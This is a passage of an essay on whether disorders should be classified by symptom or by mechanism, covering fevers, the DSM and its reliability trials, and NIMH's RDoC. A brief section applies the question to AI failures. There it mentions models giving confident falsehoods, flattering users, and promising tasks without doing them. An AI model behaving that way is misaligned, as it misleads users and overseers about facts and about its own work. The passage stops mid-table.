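# Classifying by Symptom or by Mechanism: The Debate in Psychiatry and What It Suggests for Classifying AI Failures

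## What a classification of disorders does, and the terms it uses

A nosology is a system for classifying disorders. It groups cases so that a doctor can apply to one patient what others learned from earlier patients of the same kind. It can group them by symptoms, which are what a patient reports or a doctor observes, or by mechanism, the process that produces the symptoms. Psychiatrists have argued over that choice for decades, and people who study misbehavior in artificial intelligence now face a similar one. Most of medicine settled on mechanism long ago, and the history of how doctors classified fevers helps explain why.

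### Fevers by pattern and by cause

Hippocrates and the physicians who followed him told fevers apart by their timing. A tertian fever returns after about 48 hours and a quartan fever after about 72, and both count as intermittent because the fever lifts in between. Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century London physician, made this practice systematic. His first book, published in 1666, had separate parts for continued fevers, intermittent fevers and smallpox, as Pearce (2020) records in *Thomas Sydenham, "The English Hippocrates"*. Sydenham held that diseases come in fixed species, and that doctors could identify each one by writing its "history", a careful description of its constant and distinctive features. He blamed disease on "morbific matter" in the blood and thought fever was the body's attempt to expel it. But he thought research into deeper causes was useless because God had put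 them beyond human understanding, as Leonard (1990) explains in *The theories of Thomas Sydenham (1624-1689)*. He believed a good history was enough to lead the doctor to the right treatment.

Sydenham was largely right about intermittent fevers. He relied on the bark of the Peruvian cinchona tree, the source of quinine, and the Italian physician Francesco Torti later drew a tree to show which fevers it helped. Branches with bark stood for conditions that responded, and bare branches stood for those that did not. *Bad air, amulets and mosquitoes* (Hempelmann and Krafts, 2013) recounts that only the intermittent fevers responded. Nobody knew why, and the French army doctor Charles Laveran did not see the malaria parasite in a patient's blood until 1880. For well over a century before that, doctors could match the drug to the patient from the pattern of the fever alone.

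The method fails when two causes produce the same pattern. Relapsing fever also comes in waves, with days of relative health between them. It is caused by a group of spiral bacteria, *Borrelia*, which keep changing a protein on their surface. Cutler (2026), in *Relapsing fever revisited*, links each new bout of fever to a new variant in the blood. The right treatment is an antibiotic such as tetracycline or penicillin, not a malaria drug. In Togo, where malaria is common and doctors were not looking for relapsing fever, Nordstrand, Bunikis and colleagues (2007), in *Tickborne Relapsing Fever Diagnosis Obscured by Malaria, Togo*, found a current *Borrelia* infection in 21 of 239 feverish patients. They counted only 1 of 18 infected patients who had received a drug that works against it. Clinics had mostly given the others malaria drugs, or antibiotics that the researchers classed as ineffective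 against *Borrelia*.

However, the Togo results also suggest that classifying by cause is difficult. Technicians who examined stained blood under the microscope found *Borrelia* in none of the patients. Only genetic tests on frozen samples in Sweden detected it, so even a doctor in one of those clinics who knew about the bacterium would have had no reliable way to tell who carried it. Seven of the 21 also had malaria, so for them a diagnosis of malaria was correct but incomplete.

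Thomas Insel, when he directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), criticized the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for defining disorders by clusters of symptoms. In *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), on The Health Care Blog, he likened this to building a system on "the nature of chest pain or the quality of fever". The psychiatrists Kendell and Jablensky (2003) make a similar but more sympathetic comparison in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*. They write that psychiatry is where most of medicine was 200 years ago and still has to define most of its disorders by their symptoms, because it mostly does not know the causes.

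### Syndromes, and how patients differ within them

A syndrome is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together. "Intermittent fever" is a syndrome, and so are most psychiatric diagnoses. Bruce Cuthbert of NIMH makes this point about psychiatric diagnoses in the institute's *Different Approaches to Understanding and Classifying Mental Disorders*, where he contrasts the DSM's categories with specific diseases such as influenza.

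Patients who share a syndrome can still differ greatly in their symptoms or causes, which is called heterogeneity. The psychologists Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant counted 636,120 combinations of symptoms that meet the DSM's criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses*. Causes can also differ when the symptoms look much alike, as in Togo. The variety of symptoms in a syndrome therefore doesn't show how many causes it has.

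Comorbidity is the presence of two or more diagnoses in one patient. The patient may have two separate disorders, like the seven people in Togo with both infections, or one disorder that has been diagnosed under several names. Steven Hyman, a former director of NIMH, thinks the second situation is common under the DSM. He told reporters that many people receive five diagnoses, but "they don't have five diseases". The number of diagnoses alone does not show which situation applies to a given patient.

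Saying that someone "has" a disorder treats it as a category, something either present or absent, like an infection. A dimension, such as blood pressure, varies by degree. Doctors often turn a dimension into a category by choosing a cutoff, and high blood pressure is the standard example. Kendell and Jablensky point out that blood pressure readings run continuously from healthy to dangerous with no natural gap, so doctors have to choose the cutoff on practical grounds.

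### Reliability, validity and usefulness

Reliability is how far different raters, or the same rater at different times, give a case the same label. The plain percentage of agreement overstates it, because two people who guess will sometimes guess alike. Researchers therefore use kappa, a measure that takes out the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

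Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, each diagnoses depression in half of them, and they agree about 80 of the patients. If they had assigned the diagnoses at random, they would both have said yes to about 25 patients and no to about 25 others, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

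The same 80% agreement can be worthless when a diagnosis is rare. If each psychiatrist gives the label to only 10 of the 100 patients, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The two psychiatrists never give the label to the same patient, and the 80 patients they agree on are all people neither of them labeled.

A bad classification can also be highly reliable. Two doctors with a thermometer and a calendar could agree perfectly on who has an intermittent fever and still group malaria with relapsing fever. Their classification would lack validity, which usually means the extent to which a label picks out a real and distinct condition, as shown by evidence other than the symptoms that define it. The psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze drew up an influential list of such evidence, which included laboratory findings, the later course of the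 illness, and its frequency among relatives. Kendell and Jablensky object that the list assumes disorders are separate things. A disorder that runs in families could be a distinct disease, but it could also be a trait that blends gradually into related conditions.

Their own test is stricter, and a diagnosis can pass it in either of two ways. If symptoms define the category, researchers must show a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that many patients have the syndrome, many people have a neighboring syndrome or none, and few fall in between. If something more basic defines it, such as a gene or a change in tissue, that feature must differ in kind from what doctors find in similar conditions. Huntington's disease passes because a person either has the abnormal gene or doesn't. A few mixed cases don't invalidate a category. Some people carry the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only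 some of their cells, but they are uncommon, and nobody doubts the category because of them.

A category based on symptoms can pass this test, and so be valid, even while its cause is unknown. Kendell and Jablensky think researchers could probably have shown a zone of rarity around Down's syndrome from facial and bodily features alone, long before the discovery of the extra chromosome in 1959. In 2003 they saw little evidence that most psychiatric diagnoses met this standard. But they noted that researchers had not yet done most of the studies needed to decide the matter, so the diagnoses were closer to "unproven" than to "invalid".

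Usefulness, which they call utility, is different from validity. A diagnosis is useful if it gives nontrivial information about the likely course of the illness and its response to treatment, or if it yields testable ideas about associated biological and social factors. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on who needs the diagnosis and for what, whereas validity in their sense is all or nothing and does not change with the setting. Schizophrenia, for example, may be an invaluable diagnosis for a practicing psychiatrist but of little help to a scientist exploring the genetics of psychosis. They therefore advise most clinical trials to keep to well-defined syndromes, but want researchers who look for causes to be free to group patients in other ways.

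Not everyone uses the words this way. Robert Spitzer, who led the development of the 1980 edition of the DSM, wrote of "clinical utility (validity)" as though they were one property. Other psychiatrists have proposed scoring each diagnosis by how far researchers have validated it, which assumes that validity comes in degrees. A graded notion of validity is probably more practical, but it is still worth separating validity from usefulness. Cinchona bark made "intermittent fever" an extremely useful label, but the label's usefulness was not evidence that it named a single disease.

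### Two choices, four systems

The choice between sorting by symptoms and sorting by mechanism is separate from the choice between categories and dimensions. A 2017 report by the psychologist Lee Anna Clark and colleagues discusses causes and the choice between categories and dimensions as separate issues, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Three Approaches to Understanding and Classifying Mental Disorder*. In the fever example, tertian fever is a category of symptoms, and body temperature is a dimension of symptoms. Infection with the malaria parasite is a category of mechanism, and the number of parasites in a drop of blood is a dimension of mechanism. Psychiatry has a system for each of the four combinations.

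| | Categories | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | DSM: a patient has a disorder if he or she meets its list of symptom criteria. | HiTOP (Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology): people score higher or lower on dimensions that researchers derive from how symptoms occur together. |
| Mechanism | Psychosis biotypes: researchers divide patients with psychosis into groups by biological and cognitive measurements. | RDoC (Research Domain Criteria): researchers study functions such as the response to threat, from genes to behavior, across the range from normal to abnormal. |

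The examples in the bottom row fit it imperfectly. *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013) describes RDoC as a research classification that draws on observable behavior as well as neurobiology, and NIMH does not offer it as a guide to diagnosis. Biotypes come closer to mechanism than symptoms do, but a biological measurement that separates two groups of patients may reflect an effect of the illness rather than its cause. For example, nineteenth-century pathologists found dark pigment in the organs of people who had died of malaria, and they recognized it as a disease of the blood decades before Laveran saw the parasite. The pigment, which the parasite leaves behind when it digests hemoglobin, was an excellent sign of malaria but did not cause the illness.

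### The same choice for AI models

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The finished model may still produce confident falsehoods, flattery or answers that don't follow its instructions.

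Researchers can investigate such failures by testing behavior. They give the model questions or tasks, some designed to provoke misbehavior, and record what it does. They can also use interpretability research, which studies the computations inside the network to explain the model's behavior. The mechanism behind a failure may lie outside the network, in the training that shaped the model or in the written instructions a company gives it before a user types anything.

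*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a proposal for medical-style case reports on AI models, gives an AI counterpart to the two fevers. Two models both "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. One learned errors from its training data, while the other has instructions that press it to answer even when it is unsure. Better instructions might fix the second model but would not correct the first model's errors. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which one fault in post-training may cause failures that look unrelated, such as never asking what an ambiguous request means and promising to do tasks without doing them. These examples are illustrations, not measurements of particular models, so they show that a model's behavior could fail to reveal its cause, but not how often this happens.

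People can classify both psychiatric disorders and AI failures by what an observer sees or by what causes them, and psychiatrists have had far longer to learn the drawbacks of each choice. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on whether AI failures with the same behavioral label share a cause, whether knowing a cause leads to a better remedy, and how closely a model resembles a patient.

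## The case for classifying by symptoms: the DSM

American psychiatrists tried sorting disorders by cause before they turned to symptoms. The first edition of the DSM, which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published in 1952, used names such as "depressive reaction" and "schizophrenic reaction", which implied that patients had fallen ill in response to stress or inner conflict. The second edition, in 1968, dropped the word "reaction" but kept the psychoanalytic outlook. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) counts both editions as classifications by cause. But the causes came from theory, and psychiatrists had little evidence for them.

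### Disagreement before 1980

The early manuals also gave doctors little help in deciding who had which disorder. DSM-II described anxiety neurosis as "anxious over-concern extending to panic", often with bodily symptoms, and left the rest to the doctor's judgment. Doctors often disagreed. In *You Aren’t In The DSM* (2025), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab cites a 1949 study in which three clinicians agreed on a specific diagnosis only 20% of the time and on the broad class of disorder 45% of the time.

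Hospital statistics suggested that diagnosis also differed between countries. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* cites figures from 1961 on first admissions to hospital. The rate for schizophrenia was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while the rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times higher in England and Wales. If the patients really had differed that much, the difference would have been a major clue to the causes of both illnesses.

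Psychiatrists set up the US-UK Diagnostic Project to find out whether the patients differed or only their diagnoses. Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital. When the project diagnosed both groups itself, the two hospitals looked more alike than they did in their official records. Some of the gap remained, and the researchers concluded that the patients differed as well. In 1971 Kendell and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same videotaped interviews, with three American and five English patients, to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. The audiences disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The Americans' concept of schizophrenia included part of what the British called depression, and large parts of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

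This was a problem for science as well as for patients. Researchers in New York and London could both study "schizophrenia" but in different kinds of people, so they couldn't check each other's results.

### From St. Louis to DSM-III

Robins and Guze, whose list of evidence for a diagnosis came up earlier, worked at Washington University in St. Louis, where a small group of psychiatrists had turned against psychoanalysis. In 1970 they set out five kinds of work that would establish a diagnosis:

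1. Describe the syndrome.
2. Look for laboratory findings.
3. Separate it from other disorders.
4. Follow the patients over time.
5. Study their relatives.

The results of one step could lead researchers to revisit another. For example, if some patients with a diagnosis recovered fully and others steadily declined, the group probably mixed two conditions, and the description needed tightening. Robins and Guze called this "continuing self-rectification" (quoted in Rodríguez Puente, 2026, *The DSM validation method and its decision points*). Surís and colleagues trace the method back to Sydenham. He thought research into causes was useless, but Robins and Guze expected better descriptions to make causes easier to find.

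In 1972 the St. Louis group published the Feighner criteria, explicit rules for diagnosing 15 conditions. Doctors using them could also record a patient as having an "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", and Guze and his colleagues found that this applied to as many as a third of their cases. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist in New York, then based a longer list, the Research Diagnostic Criteria (1978), on the Feighner criteria. He also led the work on DSM-III, which brought the same kind of rule into everyday practice in 1980.

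The current criteria for generalized anxiety disorder are much more specific than "anxious over-concern". The patient must have excessive anxiety and worry on more days than not for at least six months, with at least three of six listed symptoms, such as muscle tension and disturbed sleep. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment.

By design, DSM-III defines most disorders without naming a cause. Surís and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a wrong guess about the cause can lead to the wrong treatment, and that a definition that assumes no cause leaves researchers free to test any of them. If a manual defined depression as a reaction to loss, for example, every patient with the diagnosis would have suffered a loss, so researchers couldn't use the diagnosis to find out whether loss causes depression. A few diagnoses do include a cause, such as post-traumatic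 stress disorder (PTSD), which requires a traumatic event.

The people behind DSM-III disagreed about the value of reliability, meaning how consistently doctors agree on a diagnosis. In Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, Ghaemi and Ruffalo write that the St. Louis group thought reliability meaningless without validity. Spitzer argued that reliability had to come first, because nobody could test the validity of a diagnosis that doctors applied inconsistently. The DSM-III diagnoses were therefore meant as starting points for the studies Robins and Guze had described.

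Spitzer was right about the order, but the manual grew much faster than the evidence. The Feighner criteria covered 15 conditions. By one count that Aftab cites, DSM-III had 228 diagnoses and DSM-IV, in 1994, had 383. Rodríguez Puente notes that nobody systematically applied the Robins and Guze method when preparing DSM-III or its revisions.

### What people use the categories for

The simplest argument for the DSM is that it gives people who work with mental illness a common language. In the 1950s, American asylums, prisons, the Army, the Navy and the Veterans Administration together used five official classifications. Today a psychiatrist who reads "bipolar I disorder" in a referral letter knows which symptoms the previous doctor should have found, even if they disagree about its cause.

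Clinical trials need common definitions too. If one team tests a drug on people who meet the DSM criteria for depression, another team can recruit a similar group and try to repeat the result. American law added to the pressure for categories. According to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*, a 1962 amendment to the country's drug law required prescription drugs to be for specific diseases.

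Governments use diagnoses to count people with mental illness and plan services for them. The first standard American list of mental disorders came about because the Census Bureau wanted to count cases for the 1920 census. But counts from different years are comparable only if the criteria and the way doctors use them stay the same. The DSM-IV task force expected its changes to the autism criteria to raise the number of cases modestly, but Aftab reports that the rate rose from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 150 over a decade.

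Insurers also need a diagnosis before they pay. Aftab explains that American insurers rely almost entirely on the codes of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so the DSM plays a smaller part than people often assume. It prints the matching ICD code beside each disorder, which lets a doctor who diagnoses from its symptom lists find the code to put on the bill.

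Finally, doctors have to make yes-or-no choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug or admit a patient to hospital. Surís and colleagues compare psychiatry with the rest of medicine, where a breathless patient may have pneumonia, heart failure or lung cancer, and the treatment depends on which. They say schizophrenia, mood disorders and addictions likewise differ in prognosis and treatment.

Yes-or-no choices don't require categories like the DSM's. Doctors make such choices about high blood pressure by using a cutoff, which a system of dimensions could also supply. However, the other uses depend on many people adopting the same definitions, which gives the DSM a large practical advantage over any classification that exists mainly in research.

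### The rule for depression

The DSM's definition of major depression shows how such a rule works. It lists nine symptoms:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

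To be diagnosed with major depression under the DSM, a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks. At least one of the five must be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure.

There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms (126 ways to have exactly five, 84 to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight, and 1 to have all nine). Of these, 29 don't qualify because they include neither core symptom. They draw only on the other seven symptoms, and there are 21 ways to have five of those, 7 to have six, and 1 to have all seven. That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 qualifying combinations.

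Because a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, any two patients who qualify must share at least one, but they may share only one. Suppose one patient has depressed mood, poor appetite, agitation, fatigue and a sleep problem. Another has lost interest in everything, feels worthless, can't concentrate, thinks about suicide and also has a sleep problem. Both have major depression, but they share only the sleep problem. Even their sleep problems may differ, since the first patient may lie awake at night while the second sleeps twelve hours. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* counts such variants as separate symptoms and arrives at roughly 1,000 combinations, some of which have no symptom in common.

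*Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* reports that Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of the 227 combinations among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients. A defender of the DSM can reply that flexible rules are sensible when no single symptom appears in every case, and that diseases in other specialties also look different from one patient to the next. That is fair, but doctors in those specialties can often use a blood test or a scan to show that two dissimilar patients have the same disease, while doctors diagnosing depression have only the list of symptoms.

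### How well doctors agree: the DSM-5 field trials

If the main achievement of the symptom approach is that doctors agree on diagnoses, they should agree in ordinary clinics. The APA tested this before it published DSM-5 in 2013. Its field trials ran from October 2010 to February 2012 and involved 279 clinicians at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada, according to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Field Trials Posted Online by AJP* (2012).

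*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the trials' design and results. The researchers screened patients as they came to the clinic, included extra patients with rarer conditions, and corrected for this in the statistics. They did not exclude patients who had several disorders or an unclear presentation. They randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerized symptom checklist.

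The trials produced usable figures for 23 diagnoses. The table gives the kappas for some of the adult diagnoses. The researchers called a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", and anything lower "unacceptable".

| Diagnosis | Combined kappa | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
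| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

Agreement between clinicians was very good for five of the 23 diagnoses, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. For some diagnoses, it varied greatly between sites. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic agreed well about bipolar disorder, while those in San Antonio agreed only a little better than chance. The strong agreement on PTSD comes from two sites that treated veterans, where nearly half the patients had the disorder, and it may not hold in other clinics.

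The Houston site tested both PTSD and depression, which makes it possible to see what the kappas meant for patients. If both clinicians diagnose a disorder at the same rate, the chance that the second confirms the first one's diagnosis is:

rate + kappa × (1 − rate)

For PTSD, with a rate of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.69, a patient diagnosed by the first clinician had about an 82% chance of getting the same diagnosis from the second. For depression, with a rate of 0.36 and a kappa of 0.25, the chance was about 52%. A patient whom the first clinician did not diagnose with depression had a 27% chance of getting that diagnosis from the second.

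Clinicians agreed poorly on depression even though its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording was not the cause. Regier and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from patients with several overlapping disorders. Suppose a veteran has symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician records all four diagnoses, while another records only PTSD, thinking it accounts for all the symptoms. They then disagree about three diagnoses, including depression. An editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, attributes more of the disagreement to the category itself, which covers everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

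### What kappa is good enough?

Before the results came out, Helena Kraemer, the trials' chief methodologist, and her colleagues argued that people should not expect too much. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They thought 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They based these standards on results from other fields of medicine in which two doctors had examined the same patient separately. Kappas there were 0.36 to 0.60 for signs of anemia in the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

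In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to the journal, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) objected that psychiatric researchers had traditionally called any kappa below 0.4 poor. In the DSM-III trials, only values above 0.7 had counted as good, and the overall kappa was 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Spitzer and his colleagues also noted that the researchers who studied skin infections had described their own result as "poor", so it was hardly a standard for psychiatry to aim at.

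The organizers replied that the DSM-III figures were probably too high. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to include, and the researchers had trusted them to diagnose independently. Many samples were tiny, and four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three patients or fewer. In Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, Kraemer and David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, add that the DSM-IV trials had used carefully screened patients and specially trained clinicians. They believe the new trials give a truer picture of everyday diagnosis, but they concede that the low figures for depression and anxiety are a concern for treatment.

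The organizers are probably right that the older trials overstated the DSM's reliability, so we cannot be confident that agreement fell after 1980. Their standard is harder to defend, because figures from other specialties show what is common in medicine, not what is good enough for choosing a treatment. By the traditional standard, nine of the 23 diagnoses had poor reliability, and only dementia passed the 0.7 threshold Spitzer had used for DSM-III.

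Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond the DSM and American clinics. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. The doctors chose from 30 diagnoses in the ICD's tenth edition, which also uses explicit criteria. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Adjusted for chance, agreement was 0.48 on a scale that researchers interpret much like kappa. Experienced doctors did no better than beginners.

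Accuracy differed sharply between cases. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors chose the diagnosis the researchers intended, and for a typical case of depression 88% did. In one case of schizophrenia with prominent obsessions, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors fixed on the most striking symptom and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms, which should have decided the diagnosis. They had not told the doctors to check each criterion, so the study measures how doctors diagnose in practice, not how well the criteria work when followed strictly. Symptom categories seem to work well for patients with textbook symptoms, but many patients have less typical ones.

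### When labels become diseases

Steven Hyman, the former NIMH director, accepts that the DSM gave psychiatry a common language. But in 2010, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025), he argued that researchers had wrongly reified its categories, treating them as distinct diseases that exist whether or not anyone has defined them, although the evidence for this was weak. The categories then determined which questions researchers could ask and how they could answer them. Hyman called the result an unintended "epistemic prison".

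The DSM's categories are hard to replace because a better classification needs new data, and researchers collect their data using the existing categories. Suppose two different brain disorders both cause what the DSM calls depression, and a third causes depression in some people and anxiety in others. A study that compares people with depression to healthy people will mix the first two disorders together and leave out the people in whom the third causes anxiety. Researchers won't be able to tell from the weak results which of these problems they have. If journals, drug regulators and funders all expect DSM diagnoses, few researchers will group patients in any other way.

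Patients can make the same mistake. Aftab cites the psychoanalyst Nancy McWilliams, who noticed that people who once told a therapist they were painfully shy now say that they "have social phobia". The DSM diagnosis means only that the fear meets certain thresholds, and does not identify its cause.

One answer is that reification is a misuse of the DSM, not a fault in it. DSM-III's categories were supposed to be provisional, and researchers could have revised them as evidence came in. But the evidence conflicted. Aftab recounts that by the 1990s, studies of relatives suggested that schizophrenia was a broad spectrum of conditions, while studies of how patients fared suggested a narrower illness. Rodríguez Puente notes that the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who expanded the Robins and Guze list in 1980, later admitted that evidence alone cannot settle which kind of study should take priority.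 Someone also has to judge what the category is for. Ghaemi and Ruffalo are harsher and complain that psychiatrists mostly stopped at reliability, so the criteria for major depression have hardly changed since 1980.

### Are the symptoms themselves solid?

Hyman objects to how the DSM groups symptoms. Montero-Espinoza asks whether the symptoms themselves are any better founded than the groups. His example is anhedonia, the inability to enjoy normally pleasant things. It is a core symptom of depression and also occurs in schizophrenia. He compares two of the questionnaires researchers use most often to measure it.

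Loren Chapman and his colleagues published the first questionnaire in 1976. They wanted to measure a lifelong defect they believed was typical of schizophrenia, so they worded the questions to exclude the temporary loss of pleasure found in depression. One item reads "I have always had a number of favorite foods". The second questionnaire, the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale, began with 100 members of the public, who each listed five situations that gave them pleasure. Its items are about the present, such as "I would be able to enjoy my favorite meal".

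Someone who loved food all her life until she became depressed last month could truthfully agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. She would then show a sign of anhedonia on one questionnaire but not on the other. Montero-Espinoza argues that such differences can make a whole diagnosis of anhedonia depend on the choice of scale. His study is a philosophical analysis of how the two questionnaires came about. He did not give them to patients, so the study does not show how often they disagree in practice.

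The problem seems widespread across depression as a whole. Montero-Espinoza cites a 2017 study by the psychologist Eiko Fried, which compared seven common depression scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. About 40% of the symptoms appeared on only one scale, and 12% appeared on all seven. A drug could therefore seem to work on one scale but not on another. This weakens the claim that DSM categories make trials comparable, because two teams can recruit patients using the same DSM criteria and still measure different things.

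Using different measures of the same symptom can be reasonable. A researcher looking for people at lifelong risk of schizophrenia has good reason to prefer Chapman's questions, while a doctor checking whether an antidepressant is working has good reason to prefer a different measure. The mistake is treating the two scores as interchangeable. Critics who want to discard the DSM's categories but keep its symptoms face the same difficulty, because Chapman's team built a distinction between two diagnoses into the way they measured a symptom.

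### Overlap does not refute categories

In Psychiatric Times' *Categories vs Dimensions* (2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that disorders can overlap and still be separate. Many critics conclude otherwise because patients often qualify for several diagnoses, the same symptoms appear under different names, and some disorders share part of their genetic risk. Ghaemi and Ruffalo call this inference a fallacy. Stomach ulcers and heart disease can both cause chest pain, but nobody considers them a single condition. Two disorders that share a tenth of their features are still two disorders, and many cases can fall clearly on one side of a fuzzy boundary. For example, every patient with schizophrenia has psychosis at some point, while about half of those with bipolar disorder never do.

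They think the DSM contains many categories that lack scientific support, and they would replace most of its personality disorders with dimensions. They argue that evidence should decide between categories and dimensions for each disorder separately, and that it favors categories for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

They are right that overlap alone proves little, but their own test is loose. They would call something a category if most of its features differ from those of its neighbors, so the answer depends on which features one counts. A strong genetic influence does not make an illness a category either, though they suggest it does for these two. Height is also strongly genetic, and they list it as a dimension. Kendell and Jablensky's zone of rarity is a better test because it is based on how many patients fall between two disorders, not on how many features the disorders share.

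The comparison with ulcers also depends on physical evidence that psychiatry mostly lacks. Doctors know that ulcers and heart disease are different because they can see a hole in the stomach lining or a blocked artery. With only the chest pain to go on, they would have had much more trouble telling the two apart.

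## The case for classifying by mechanism: RDoC

In 2008 NIMH, the main US government funder of mental health research, decided to look for the physical evidence that psychiatry lacked, without limiting the search to the DSM's categories.

NIMH's strategic plan set four tasks, according to lecture slides from Massachusetts General Hospital's continuing-education program (MGH CME, 2020). Researchers were to identify basic components of behavior that may span several disorders, such as the regulation of emotion, and find out how each one varies from normal to abnormal. They were also to develop reliable measures of these components and work out how genes, biology, behavior and environment combine in them. In 2009, an NIMH working group began turning the plan into a framework, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). More than 200 scientists took part, according to NIMH's *About RDoC*.

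### How labels can hide causes

Insel and colleagues (2010) announced the project in *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)* and argued from the history of medicine that symptom labels can fail to track causes. The label "diabetes" covers both people who have lost the cells that make insulin and people who make insulin but respond to it poorly, while syphilis is one disease that produces several syndromes. Insel and colleagues thought psychiatry had both problems. Geneticists had linked missing or repeated stretches of DNA to mental illness, but the resulting conditions did not match autism, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder as the manuals define them.

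Studying patients with different underlying causes as one group weakens the measured effect of each cause, and can greatly increase the number of participants needed to detect it. Suppose one in four patients with depression has a fault in the brain's response to reward, and the fault lowers some measurement by one standard deviation, roughly the typical spread among healthy people. A study comparing only those patients with healthy people would need about 17 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a study of all patients with depression, the average difference would be only a quarter as large, and each group would need more than 250 people for the same chance of detecting it.

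Insel thought psychiatric researchers had for decades wrongly discarded biological markers that failed to match a DSM category. In a 2013 post on The Health Care Blog, he compared this to rejecting the electrocardiogram (EKG) because many patients with chest pain have a normal one. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and the EKG picks out exactly those 20. It is a perfect test for heart attacks, but if it is judged as a test for chest pain, it misses 80% of cases. Insel wanted researchers to collect genetic, imaging and cognitive data first, and then see how patients group together.

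Insel also wrote that NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". Some journalists concluded that it was abandoning the manual, but Scientific American's *No One Is Abandoning the DSM* pointed out that he never wrote that. About two weeks after the post, he and Jeffrey Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, issued a joint statement on the two systems (Psychiatric News Alert, *Lieberman, Insel Issue Joint Statement About DSM-5 and RDoC*, 2013). NIMH still funds research on DSM disorders.

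Insel was right that DSM labels could hide causes, but it is harder to show that they have. The psychiatrist Michael First, in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, notes that 30 years of intensive research after DSM-III had not produced one biological marker or gene that was useful for diagnosis. He partly blames the DSM, but thinks the main reason is that the causes turned out to be much more complex than researchers had expected. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* goes further and argues that if a disorder arises from interactions among many systems, researchers may be unable to attribute it to any one mechanism, however they group the patients. The failure to find markers fits that explanation as well as Insel's. To tell the two apart, researchers need to find out whether new groupings work better.

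### The matrix

RDoC is a framework for research, not a diagnostic manual. It contains no disorders, and NIMH does not intend it to replace the DSM.

Its best-known part is a large table called the matrix. The rows are functions, which NIMH calls constructs and groups into six domains. NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* describes them as follows:

| Domain | What it covers | Examples of constructs |
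|---|---|---|
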